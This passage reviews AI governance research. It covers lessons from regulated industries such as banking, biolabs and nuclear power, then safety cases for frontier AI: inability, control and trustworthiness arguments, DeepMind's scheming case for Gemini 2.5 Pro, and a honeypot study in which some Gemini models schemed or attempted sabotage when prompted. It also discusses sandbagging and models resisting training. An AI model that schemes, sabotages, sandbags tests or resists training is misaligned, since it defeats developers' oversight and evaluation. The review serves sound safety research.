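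He especially wanted industries with high stakes, such as nuclear power and laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. He also wanted standards that require creative risk assessment or even adversarial audits, because a checklist will not reveal what an AI model can do. He asked for failures as well as successes, citing the credit ratings that misled investors before 2008. He was most interested in voluntary standards that had shaped later regulation. Authors did not need to be experts, as long as they could find out how a standard worked.

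One reader replied that the most useful cases would be industries where people had started out confused about what safety required, since nobody knows how to verify that a very capable AI system is safe. A member of the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act answered that when experts cannot agree on any method of showing that a product is safe enough, committees write the standard without a route to compliance, and the company has to find another legal route or keep the product off the market.

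### Forty studies

In June 2024 Karnofsky published a list of the studies he had permission to share. There are 40:

| Sector | Studies | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine, biology and chemistry | 8 | Canadian laboratories, drug development, research ethics boards |
| Aviation | 4 | US aviation regulation, airline safety audits |
| Nuclear | 6 | US reactor regulation, international safeguards, liability |
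| Information security | 2 | US and international security standards |
| Finance | 5 | Bank stress tests, the Basel Accords, payment card security |
| Environment | 2 | Sustainable forestry, the EU's environmental audits |
| Miscellaneous | 13 | Car crash tests, fair trade, doping controls in boxing, the Apollo 11 quarantine |

Unlike most of the other cases studied, the Apollo program resembles frontier AI in that NASA had to guard against a hazard, microbes from the Moon, without knowing whether it existed.

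Karnofsky's project paid for most of the studies directly. Some authors worked for free, and others sent in or adapted work they had done for another project. The list has 32 named authors and one anonymous contributor but does not give their qualifications, so any count of specialists is rough. At least two knew their industry well. Paul Rubinson is a historian of nuclear weapons and the scientists who opposed them, and Carl Robichaud had worked on nuclear policy for years. Most of the others seem to have been generalists. Moritz von Knebel wrote six studies, covering chemicals, aviation, nuclear safeguards and probabilistic risk assessment.

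Karnofsky had hoped to write up his reflections after reading all the studies. By June 2024 this had taken so long that he published the list by itself, and he does not appear to have published the reflections since. The collection therefore has no overall conclusion, and readers have to judge each study's lessons separately.

### Two studies of banking

The anonymous study is about bank stress tests, which check whether a bank would survive a severe recession. Suppose a bank has $40 billion of capital, the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. The regulator describes a recession with 10% unemployment and falling share prices, and its model predicts that the bank would lose $25 billion. That would leave $15 billion. If the regulator requires $18 billion, the bank has to raise another $3 billion or pay smaller dividends.

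The study's most useful conclusion for AI is that developers should not know the details of the tests their models will face. The US Federal Reserve did not disclose the models it used to test banks, so the banks could not design their balance sheets to pass. The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to explain any update to its model, and never made one. Its harshest scenario was a 13% fall in house prices. Prices fell by 18%, and the two companies, which had passed easily, needed a $191 billion bailout.

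It is much less certain that stress tests prevent crises. They restored confidence in 2009, but no comparable crisis has tested them since. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, although the strictest tests were aimed at larger banks. Critics also suggest that banks now pass because the tests have become too mild. Some of the study's lessons go well beyond the evidence. It infers from the success of the independent central banks that the US military should perhaps play a larger role in AI regulation, because the military also has professional leaders rather than political appointees.

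The Basel Accords are international standards for how much capital banks must hold. The first accord required $8 million of capital for a $100 million corporate loan, but $4 million for the same amount in home mortgages, which it treated as half as risky. More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted the Basel standards to some degree, although the committee that sets them has no power to impose them.

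The Basel study, which took about six weeks, found that this success depended on slow, continuous consensus-building. A German bank's collapse in 1974 prompted central bankers to set up the Basel Committee, but the first accord came only in 1988. Work on the second began in 1999, and countries were still putting it into practice when the financial crisis struck in 2008. The study therefore advised against relying on standards to delay advanced AI. It found that voluntary standards could still be useful early on, mainly because they would put in place the people and organisations that later standards need.

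Everyone also knew what a banking crisis looked like, which gave bankers an advantage that AI regulators lack. The Basel Committee never had to deal with malicious users, which the author considered a serious limit on the comparison.

The two studies give different impressions of how standards spread. The Basel rules needed years of negotiation, but stress tests spread around the world without formal coordination, because other central banks wanted to copy the success of the American tests in 2009. An AI test that visibly worked might spread the same way. But the American tests calmed the markets almost at once, whereas a test that prevents a rare disaster has no such visible result.

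### Canadian laboratories

Hadshar, in *Canadian biorisk regulation*, studied the rules for Canadian laboratories that work with dangerous microbes. The work took about 16 hours and relied mostly on government documents and a conversation with one official. (Hadshar also wrote the collection's survey of biosafety standards, which took about 40 hours and drew on interviews with experts.)

Canada requires a licence to work with listed human pathogens, with a few exceptions. Inspectors visit laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens every year, and those that handle moderately dangerous ones about every eight years. A laboratory must submit a risk assessment before working with a microbe that is not in the official database. Licence holders must report accidents, and the government does not punish them for reporting.

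*A case study of regulation done well*, as Hadshar called the study when posting it online, gives the probability that Hadshar would still believe each main claim after another 40 hours of work. Few studies of this kind include such estimates. Hadshar put 75% on the system being quite effective compared with others, and 70% on it handling very extreme events less well than ordinary ones.

One reason for doubt is that the government's main measure of success is the share of compliance problems that laboratories deal with on time, which has been at least 98% in recent years. By this measure, a laboratory that had 50 problems and fixed them all on schedule would score higher than one that had a single problem and fixed it late. This may be a sensible way to manage minor infections, but after an accident that could start a pandemic, it is too late to fix the problem. An AI company that measured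 its safety by how quickly it responded to incidents would face the same difficulty.

The Canadian government had also estimated that an outbreak like SARS would cost more than 200 times as much as a year of the regulations. Lowering the yearly chance of such an outbreak by half a percentage point would therefore pay for them, since 0.005 × 200 = 1. Canada could use the actual costs of SARS for this calculation, whereas an AI regulator would have to guess at both the damage and the reduction in risk.

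Hadshar found little criticism of the system, and none of it fundamental. But a few months earlier, *Major gaps in Canada’s rules for high-security labs, federal experts warned* (Reevely, 2023) had reported outdated legislation and a shortage of expertise, just as Canada was planning many new laboratories. Canada had kept all its most dangerous pathogens in one federal facility, and officials now had to consider licensing private facilities for the first time. After a five-year evaluation, the government consulted on changes to the regulations (Public Health Agency of Canada, *What we heard*).

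The regime may well have been "done well" for a single government facility, but AI is more like the situation Canada was moving towards, in which private organisations do much of the riskiest work. The official Hadshar interviewed had previously worked in tobacco regulation, where companies cared less about public health than laboratory scientists do. The official expected commercial motives to matter more in AI too.

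### From a commissioned study to an Oxford paper

Morgan Simpson and Robert Trager contributed *Lessons for AI from Aviation and Nuclear* to the collection, along with a study of airline safety audits. Alejandro Ortega wrote the study of US nuclear regulation. This work led to a joint paper by Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Safety engineers at the University of York cited the paper in 2026, though in this field it is usually AI researchers who cite safety engineers.

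Simpson and colleagues argue that voluntary safety programmes can reduce the risks of frontier AI without overburdening companies, because the companies have the expertise and money to deal with new dangers. They draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, where industry groups helped to improve safety. They use these lessons to make five recommendations for AI consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators.

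*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains what sustains the nuclear programme. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants. INPO has close links to the industry's mutual insurer, so an operator that neglects safety is accountable to the companies that share its losses. Federal regulators also oversee the operators. Operators accept this oversight because one bad accident could turn the public against every plant in the country.

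Frontier AI companies may share a reputation in the same way, but they compete much more directly than American nuclear operators did when they founded INPO. Most of those operators served separate regions, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. An AI company that explains how it made a model safer may also reveal how it made the model better. Airlines also compete but still share safety information, which makes aviation the more encouraging comparison.

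It is also unclear how much of the improvement in nuclear safety INPO caused. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was moving away from detailed rules in the same period, a shift that the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) traces to complaints from operators. A history of American nuclear regulation gives much of the credit to better probabilistic risk assessment, although a *Book Review* doubts that "a bunch of shaky numbers" could have achieved so much. Because peer inspections, better regulation and better calculations overlapped, a study of this one industry can't show which of them an AI regulator should copy.

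### Microsoft's eight fields

Microsoft used experts, whereas Karnofsky had mostly used generalists. In December 2024 its Office of Responsible AI brought together independent specialists in civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. They included Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA who had questioned how well approval regulation fits AI. The specialists' involvement was uptake at the level of participation.

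The main finding of Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* is that every testing system trades off goals such as safety, efficiency and innovation. Strict tests before release, like those for aircraft and drugs, give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to adapt. Microsoft found genome editing and nanoscience especially instructive for general-purpose AI, because the risks in those fields depend heavily on how people use the technology. The experts favoured flexible rules for particular uses. According to Microsoft, good testing requires defining exactly what is measured and why, following a standard method, and producing results that decision-makers can interpret.

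These are reasonable conclusions, but Microsoft has a stake in them. Rules for particular uses place more of the burden on the hospital or bank that uses an AI model and less on the developer. Microsoft both develops models and sells finished AI products, so it would still carry some of the burden, but it would avoid the licences for developing models that some researchers had proposed. The conclusions also depend heavily on which industry is used for comparison. Genome editing is a precedent for regulating each use, whereas Canada's pathogen rules are a precedent for licensing the research itself, whatever its purpose.

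Microsoft also groups bank stress tests with systems in which tests mainly provide information and less often trigger enforcement. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Judge calls stress tests one of the most important regulatory innovations to come out of the 2008 crisis. Karnofsky's anonymous author thought they worked largely because they had consequences. American banks that failed the tests could not make planned payouts to shareholders, and Citigroup lost 6% of its market value after failing in 2014. A policymaker who read only Microsoft's summary could therefore conclude that AI tests should be advisory, when the anonymous study could support the opposite conclusion.

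Microsoft published the eight case studies separately, so readers can compare them with the lessons the company drew. In a white paper, it also turned those lessons into recommendations for policymakers.

### Security rules and risk thresholds

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at the think tank RAND studied the narrower problem of how to get AI companies to protect their models from theft and sabotage. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, they compared American security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They say they studied seven regimes, although their overview lists eight. They also interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

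They found that a regime needs a capable organisation to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Their examples of failure are the most instructive part:

- **Enforcement.** The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for decades, and some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made them enforceable in 2005, two years after a huge blackout.
- **Staff.** The office that protects American health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while the number of data breaches rose sharply.
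- **Verification.** Some of the scanning tools used to check payment card security missed known weaknesses, so companies received certificates they should not have had.
- **Requirements.** The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities for more than a decade.

Mitch and colleagues then rated four options for AI. Government-enforced standards scored "high" for security, industry certification "medium-low" and self-regulation "low". These ratings are plausible but rest mainly on reasoning about incentives. The researchers could not conclude which approach works best because there was too little public data on how secure the regulated companies are.

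*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, written by Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies then have to show that their products meet the limit, and inspectors check repeatedly. Özcan found that AI companies mostly govern themselves, with loosely defined thresholds and no mandatory outside checks.

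RAND's examples help explain why self-regulation works in some industries but not others. The payment card industry wrote its own rules because fraud at one careless shop costs banks and card companies money. A leak from a chemical plant mostly harms the neighbours, so the government intervened. By this logic, AI companies have good reasons to cooperate to prevent the theft of their models, but weaker reasons to limit the harm their models do to outsiders.

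### Testing the analogies

The safest industries attract the most attention, which can mislead researchers. Suppose 20 industries have serious accidents, and ten of them set up a voluntary safety body. Four of those ten become very safe, but so do four of the ten without one, so the safety bodies made no difference. A researcher who studies only the four safe industries that had one may still recommend a safety body to AI companies. Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which consortia had been key to improving safety, so their paper can show how such bodies can improve safety, but not how often they succeed. The electric grid before 2005 is a useful counterexample.

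The conclusions also tend to suit the studies' sponsors. Karnofsky was interested in voluntary standards that later become law, and the stress test author found it highly plausible that AI companies' own practices would become law. Microsoft found flexibility valuable. This doesn't prove bias, because sponsors naturally choose subjects they already consider promising, but it makes surprising results more informative than expected ones. For example, the Basel author wanted to help develop AI standards but concluded that an international one would probably come too late to slow AI down.

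*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on different cases, in which oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do. The report defends case comparison as a standard method in law, economics and public health. It explicitly avoids claiming that AI companies have the same motives, but concludes from these cases that the public should get early access to safety information.

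*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many of their lessons do not need the technologies to be similar, though many critics think AI is too different from other technologies for such comparisons to work. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected a United States proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, seeing it as a way to preserve American dominance. The lesson that rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead depends on politics, so it applies to AI even though software has little in common with uranium.

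Hatz adds that it is useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is true, but it creates a risk that no comparison can ever count as a bad one, because similarities and differences both produce lessons. A fairer test is to write down what made a policy work in its original industry, and then check whether each condition holds for AI. For INPO, the result might look like this:

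| Condition | US nuclear power | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Probably |
| Companies can share safety lessons without helping competitors | Mostly | Much less |
| An insurer can put pressure on careless members | Yes | Not yet |
| A regulator can step in if the industry fails | Yes | Only partly |
| People agree on what good performance is | Largely | No |

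On this reading, AI companies could copy INPO's inspections but should not expect the same results until insurers and regulators have more power. The last row of the table is perhaps the hardest to change. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which draws on clinical research and aviation, notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

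Some lessons recur across different industries. Strict rules usually follow a disaster, as in banking, nuclear power and the electric grid, although governments sometimes act first, as with the chemical security rules. Aviation and Canadian biosafety both encourage people to report accidents by keeping reports separate from punishment. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends the same for AI, with independent investigators. This lesson is among the best supported because it depends on people's fear of blame, which is much the same in aviation, laboratories and AI companies.

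The studies differ on whether regulation is hard to reverse. Microsoft's experts warned that early design choices are difficult to scale down or undo. But the law behind the chemical security rules expired in 2023, and the government can no longer enforce them. Nuclear regulation is also changing, partly because of AI. According to the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), AI companies' demand for electricity has put pressure on regulators to reconsider long-standing radiation safety principles. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975 because its predecessor both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Just Security warns that recent executive orders could bring back that conflict of interest by moving much of the licensing authority to the Department of Energy.

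## From 2024: safety cases adapted to frontier AI

In Britain, a nuclear operator can largely choose how to make a plant safe, but it has to explain in a safety case why its choices are good enough. In 2024, several research groups proposed that AI developers do the same for frontier models.

AI researchers often use the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case. Its Defence Standard 00-56 requires a structured argument that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case. Good test results alone do not meet this definition, because someone still has to explain why they are enough. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) add that the argument has to be about outcomes, not just whether the developer followed best practice, and that reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

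### Safety cases in British industry

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries followed, usually after accidents. An explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England in 1974, and two years later a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of toxic dioxin. *Regulatory reform*, a history by the consultancy Risktec, credits these accidents and the European law that followed with spreading safety cases to other major hazards. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry led to safety case regulations for offshore installations. Barrell (1992), who then headed the regulator's offshore division, remarked that it often takes a major accident to prompt a fundamental review of the rules. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025),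 the rail, car, aviation, medical and defence industries now use safety cases too.

Companies in the older industries traditionally showed that a product was safe by following design rules. Critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Under goal-setting regulation, the law sets out what a company has to achieve and the company works out how. This is close to management-based regulation, under which a cannery writes its own hygiene plan, but a safety case puts more weight on the argument that the plan makes the product safe enough.

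In Britain the goal comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. For example, a plant might have 40 years left to run and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do £500 million of harm. The expected harm is £500 million × 0.0001 × 40 = £2 million, so a new pump that halves the risk is worth £1 million. A £1.5 million pump would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the operator would probably still have to buy it. The operator can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, as it would be for a £50 million pump. An operator therefore cannot stop looking for improvements just because it has met a numerical limit.

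The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors, explains that a safety case is primarily for the people who run the plant. The case sets out, for instance, the operating limits they must follow and the equipment they must inspect and maintain. It also covers the plant's whole life. At the design stage it mostly states intentions, which the operator has to back with evidence before the plant starts up, and even the first version has to address how to dismantle the plant.

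The guide has an appendix on a safety case that failed. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, described how fuel could reach pipes heated to 400 degrees, and how years of leaks had come to seem normal. In 2004–05 the ministry had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to contractors, who produced a large amount of paperwork but missed the danger.

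Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, partly because serious accidents are rare. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but this is weaker evidence than the studies of food poisoning and air pollution provide for management-based regulation.

### Two notations

A safety case can run to thousands of pages, so engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a UK association of safety engineers, defines six main elements. For the pressure tank discussed earlier, which has a relief valve and an automatic shutdown, they might look like this:

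| Element | What it contains | Tank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A claim | The tank will burst less than once in 100,000 years |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals below it | A burst needs a pressure surge and the failure of both devices |
| Context | The setting in which the claim holds | This plant, where pressure surges about once every two years |
| Assumption | A statement the author does not try to prove | The two devices fail independently |
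| Justification | Why the author considers a step acceptable | Engineers commonly combine failure rates in this way |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The manufacturers' test records |

In that example, both devices relied on the same sensor, so the assumption was false. Drawing the diagram would have put the assumption in its own labelled oval, where a reviewer could question it, but would not have corrected the mistake. The standard warns that using GSN does not make an argument true.

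The other main notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), comes from Adelard, Khlaaf's former firm, and has only the three basic elements in its name. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that people can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence supports the claim, and the argument explains why the evidence is sufficient.

### The first proposals for frontier AI

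Engineers had already written safety cases for AI built for a specific task, such as driving a car. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) asked how a developer could argue that a general-purpose system would not cause a catastrophe. They sorted the possible arguments into four categories and compared them to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond.

- **Inability.** The robber is an infant. The AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
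- **Control.** The robber is in jail, just as oversight and restrictions may stop an AI system from doing harm it could otherwise do.
- **Trustworthiness.** The robber does not steal. The system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference.** The head of the security service says the diamond is safe. AI advisers that have earned people's trust vouch for the system.

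Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as AI became more powerful.

Clymer and colleagues took GSN from the older industries and modelled their procedure on methods such as failure modes and effects analysis. The developer lists the catastrophes to rule out and divides the operation into parts, such as an AI agent and the software that monitors it. It then examines how these parts could cause a catastrophe, alone or together. Khlaaf's objection to using failure modes and effects analysis for AI has less force here, because they borrowed its way of dividing up a system and did not depend on known failure rates.

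Clymer and colleagues also changed the safety case to cover only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths. The developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe is below a threshold, perhaps 0.1%, for a limited period after deployment. A nuclear safety case begins with the design of the plant, but Clymer and colleagues concentrated on deployment, though they said developers could adapt the framework to decisions about training.

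Another change concerned the "risk case", an argument that a system is dangerous. Haddon-Cave had proposed after the Nimrod inquiry that risk cases should replace safety cases. Clymer and colleagues recommended that regulators read both, with outside experts writing the risk case, in effect putting the AI system on trial. This would help reviewers catch omissions like the one in the Nimrod case, which they may not notice if they read only the developer's argument.

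Buhl and colleagues, from GovAI, examined how companies and governments would use safety cases. Inside a company, one team would write the case, a separate team or an outside auditor would review it, and senior managers would decide whether to deploy the model. Companies already had frontier safety frameworks, which cover all of a company's models. A safety case covers a single model and also has to justify the framework. In the hacking example, the policy's threshold was 20 test tasks out of 50. A developer whose model completed 12 has followed the policy, but in a safety case it would also have to explain why 20 is the right threshold.

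A government could require developers to submit safety cases just to keep officials informed, or it could use them to judge whether developers had met a legal duty to manage risk. A court could also consult one when deciding whether a developer had been negligent. Buhl and colleagues compared safety cases with specific rules and thought that frontier AI probably met several conditions that favour safety cases. Most of these conditions also favour principles over detailed rules.

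The comparison was less clear on regulatory capture. Companies can lobby over the wording of a rule, but a regulator that judges each safety case individually has more room to do favours, and may learn less about the technology if it never has to write rules. Outsiders may also be unable to check its decisions if the safety cases are secret. A British nuclear inspector can draw on published principles and decades of earlier cases, but an AI regulator would have neither.

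Buhl and colleagues sketched an illustrative safety case whose objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. A nuclear operator that met such a limit would still have to consider further improvements under ALARP. Testing also probably could not support such a small figure, since establishing even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes many tests.

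The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, had already started a research programme on safety cases in August 2024. It adopted the Ministry of Defence definition but planned to write "sketches" for models more advanced than any that existed, with an emphasis on loss of human control. A sketch contains the argument a developer might make and a guess at the supporting evidence. AISI thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for such models, because every known method of making them safe depended on solving open research problems.

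A sketch has some precedent in the source industries, since a nuclear safety case also starts as a statement of intentions. A reactor designer can usually rely on established physics and engineering, but AISI had to assume the results of experiments that might fail. AISI considered this a reason to start early. Researchers disagreed about how likely severe risks were and which safety methods would work, and a detailed public sketch would give them something specific to criticise.

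### An inability argument in full

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between GovAI and AISI, set out the first detailed safety case template for one kind of risk. It shows how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues thought developers were already relying on this argument whenever they cited capability tests as a sign of safety, but were leaving most of its steps unstated.

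The argument moves from a broad claim to narrower ones in two ways. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, and the developer then has to show that no part is missing. Substitution replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test, and the developer has to show that the test represents the world well enough. The main steps are:

| Claim | Support | Defeater (a doubt that would undermine the step) |
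| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploying the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | It creates none through familiar kinds of attack, and the developer can respond to new kinds | A new kind of attack does harm before anyone can respond |
| The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | Expert advice on which attackers, methods and targets to consider | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
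| A model that fails the chosen test tasks could not give this help in reality | Experiments with people of known skill, and expert judgment | The developer picks tasks that its model does badly |
| The model scored below the threshold | Test results, which outsiders have reviewed | The testers made errors |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Records of the testing methods and of further training on similar tasks | Attackers have better data, or the model underperforms on purpose |

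The second row is one of several scenarios in a full case. To keep the number manageable, Goemans and colleagues propose that developers test the easiest attacks that could cause serious harm, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that attacks that are easy for people are also easy for models. If a model is unusually good at one difficult skill, the developer has to notice and add a scenario for it.

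A developer cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so it promises to monitor the model's use, revise the safety case when the threat changes, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues noted that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. If it has published the model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model at all.

The hacking example shows where the argument can fail. The fourth claim in the table seemed true because the model's first score, 17, was below the threshold. But the testers had allowed too few attempts, so the last claim was false and the score was weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the model. As a result, none of the claims above the last one had enough support. The developer can then no longer argue that the model is unable to cause harm, and has to find another argument or keep the model off the market,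 though this does not prove that the model would cause harm.

Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because it is simpler than GSN, and drew on templates that Bloomfield, Khlaaf and others had written for autonomous vehicles. They thought the wider literature on safety cases offered only a basic method that might not suit frontier AI. They rejected a numerical objective like the one in the earlier GovAI sketch, because nobody could measure the risks reliably and a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence allowed.

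Their template treats the acceptable level of risk as decided elsewhere, with the benefits of AI already taken into account. It has no step for the developer to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). ALARP would require a developer to consider a cheap safeguard even for a model that easily passed every test.

### Open problems and a case for a real model

In February 2025 Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, set out how developers could use safety cases to meet the commitments in their frameworks, and listed research questions. In a summary, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. They also suggest uses after deployment. For example, if someone posts online a way around a model's safeguards, the company's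 staff could check whether the safety case had allowed for it. Such continued use is closer to nuclear operators' practice than writing a safety case for a single decision.

Researchers had not agreed on how to word the top claim. They had proposed a probability of catastrophe over a deployment period, a yearly probability of mass deaths, and the absence of "unacceptable" cyber risk. They had not agreed on a notation either. Clymer and colleagues used GSN, while Goemans and colleagues used CAE. Open technical questions included how far test results generalise and whether future models might deliberately do badly in tests (sandbagging).

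Another problem was how to express confidence. In the cyber template each claim is either true or false, but a developer is rarely certain, and small doubts about each claim can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If an argument needs ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the claims are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

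Google DeepMind applied the method to a real model in 2025. Its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which raised substantial concerns about the case, describes its structure. The top claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming while the company uses it internally. The argument has two branches:

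1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need to be as good as the most skilled humans at acting without being noticed, and would also need situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is operating. DeepMind supported this with published research and its own analysis of possible threats.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. DeepMind supported this with tests on tasks that stand in for them.

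If both branches are true, the top claim follows. With this structure, DeepMind does not have to prove that the model's goals are the intended ones, which would be much harder. But the argument depends heavily on the first branch, because a low score on stealth tests would not rule out severe harm that a model could do without stealth. The cyber template lists many ways to cause harm and tests for the easiest, whereas DeepMind looked for abilities that every way of causing harm would require.

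### What happens as models improve

Inability arguments are easiest to make for weak models. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* warns that confidence in them should fall as a model's scores approach the threshold. In the hacking example, extra attempts raised the score by nine tasks. A model that started at 3 could gain nine and still be far below 20, so its developer would not need to know exactly how good the tests were. A model that started at 17 would pass 20 with the same gain, so the argument would depend on the quality of the tests. Clymer and colleagues call this distance from danger a "margin of safety", and it shrinks as developers make a model more capable.

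Tests are also better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot, because a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. Clymer and colleagues recommended training the model on examples of the task before concluding that it lacks the ability. This helps, but the examples may be poor, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training.

Clymer and colleagues rated capability tests "strong" for practicality and for the confidence they can provide, but "weak" for scalability. Even perfect tests would not support the argument that AI systems lack dangerous abilities for long, because a system that could do half of all the economically valuable mental work in a large country would probably have some of those abilities. Its developer would then have to explain why a capable system will not cause a catastrophe.

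AISI expected safety arguments for moderately capable models to combine inability with safeguards against misuse. For more capable models, which might sandbag tests or try to undermine safeguards, it began working on arguments from trustworthiness. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which one AI system points out flaws in another's answers. The argument's four main claims are that the agent has become good at debating, that an agent good at debating is mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that occasional errors will do little damage.

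The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which is still an open research question. The sketch is partly meant to identify such questions. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explained that AISI's alignment team uses such arguments to divide a large problem into smaller ones that different researchers can work on at the same time. In a nuclear plant, a claim without evidence is a reason to delay the next stage, but AISI also treats it as a problem to research.

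Developers have begun to test what their models would do as well as what they can do. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research software, with opportunities for the models to pursue their own goals. The models did not scheme unprompted, but some schemed or attempted sabotage when the instructions encouraged them to act independently or gave them a hidden goal. Results like these could support a trustworthiness argument for ordinary use, and they also identify conditions under which that argument would fail.

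Anthropic has published risk reports, which the evaluation group METR has reviewed. Other researchers have tried to adapt the method to AI. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) argues that traditional safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, while an AI system's risks can change with further training or a new use. It offers reusable templates in response. These may save developers work, but they cannot supply the missing evidence. Researchers surveyed for *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* generally thought that some convincing cases were possible, but that comprehensive ones for catastrophic risks were unlikely for at least four years.

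## From 2025: assurance engineers review the safety cases

AI researchers wrote most of the first safety cases for frontier AI. From 2025, specialists in assurance (producing and checking justified confidence that a system is safe) began to publish detailed responses. The two most thorough appeared in spring 2026. One is a critique from the University of York, where Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) was developed. The other is a claim-by-claim review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

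### The York critique

Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. had introduced safety cases as a method that dangerous industries already use. Feakins et al. set this out as an argument that AI developers should write safety cases because safety-critical industries have used them and those industries' techniques can be carried over to frontier AI. But if developers carry over none of the relevant techniques, the experience of other industries is no longer a reason to expect the method to work. Developers would then only be presenting evidence at the time of release, and should call it something else.

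The logic is sound, but it removes only one reason for writing safety cases. Others remain, such as AISI's hope that a detailed public sketch would give researchers something specific to criticise. Feakins and colleagues also accept that every paper they surveyed used some of the older literature. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the method those papers left out, and the answer depends on Feakins and colleagues' more specific criticisms.

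The most serious criticism is that AI researchers write the safety argument after building the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made while designing it, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of its safety case. For a language model, the equivalent decisions might include what to remove from the training data, or whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues found little about such decisions in the AI papers. The evidence that a model was safe was mainly that its developer had looked for dangerous behaviour at the end of development and found none.

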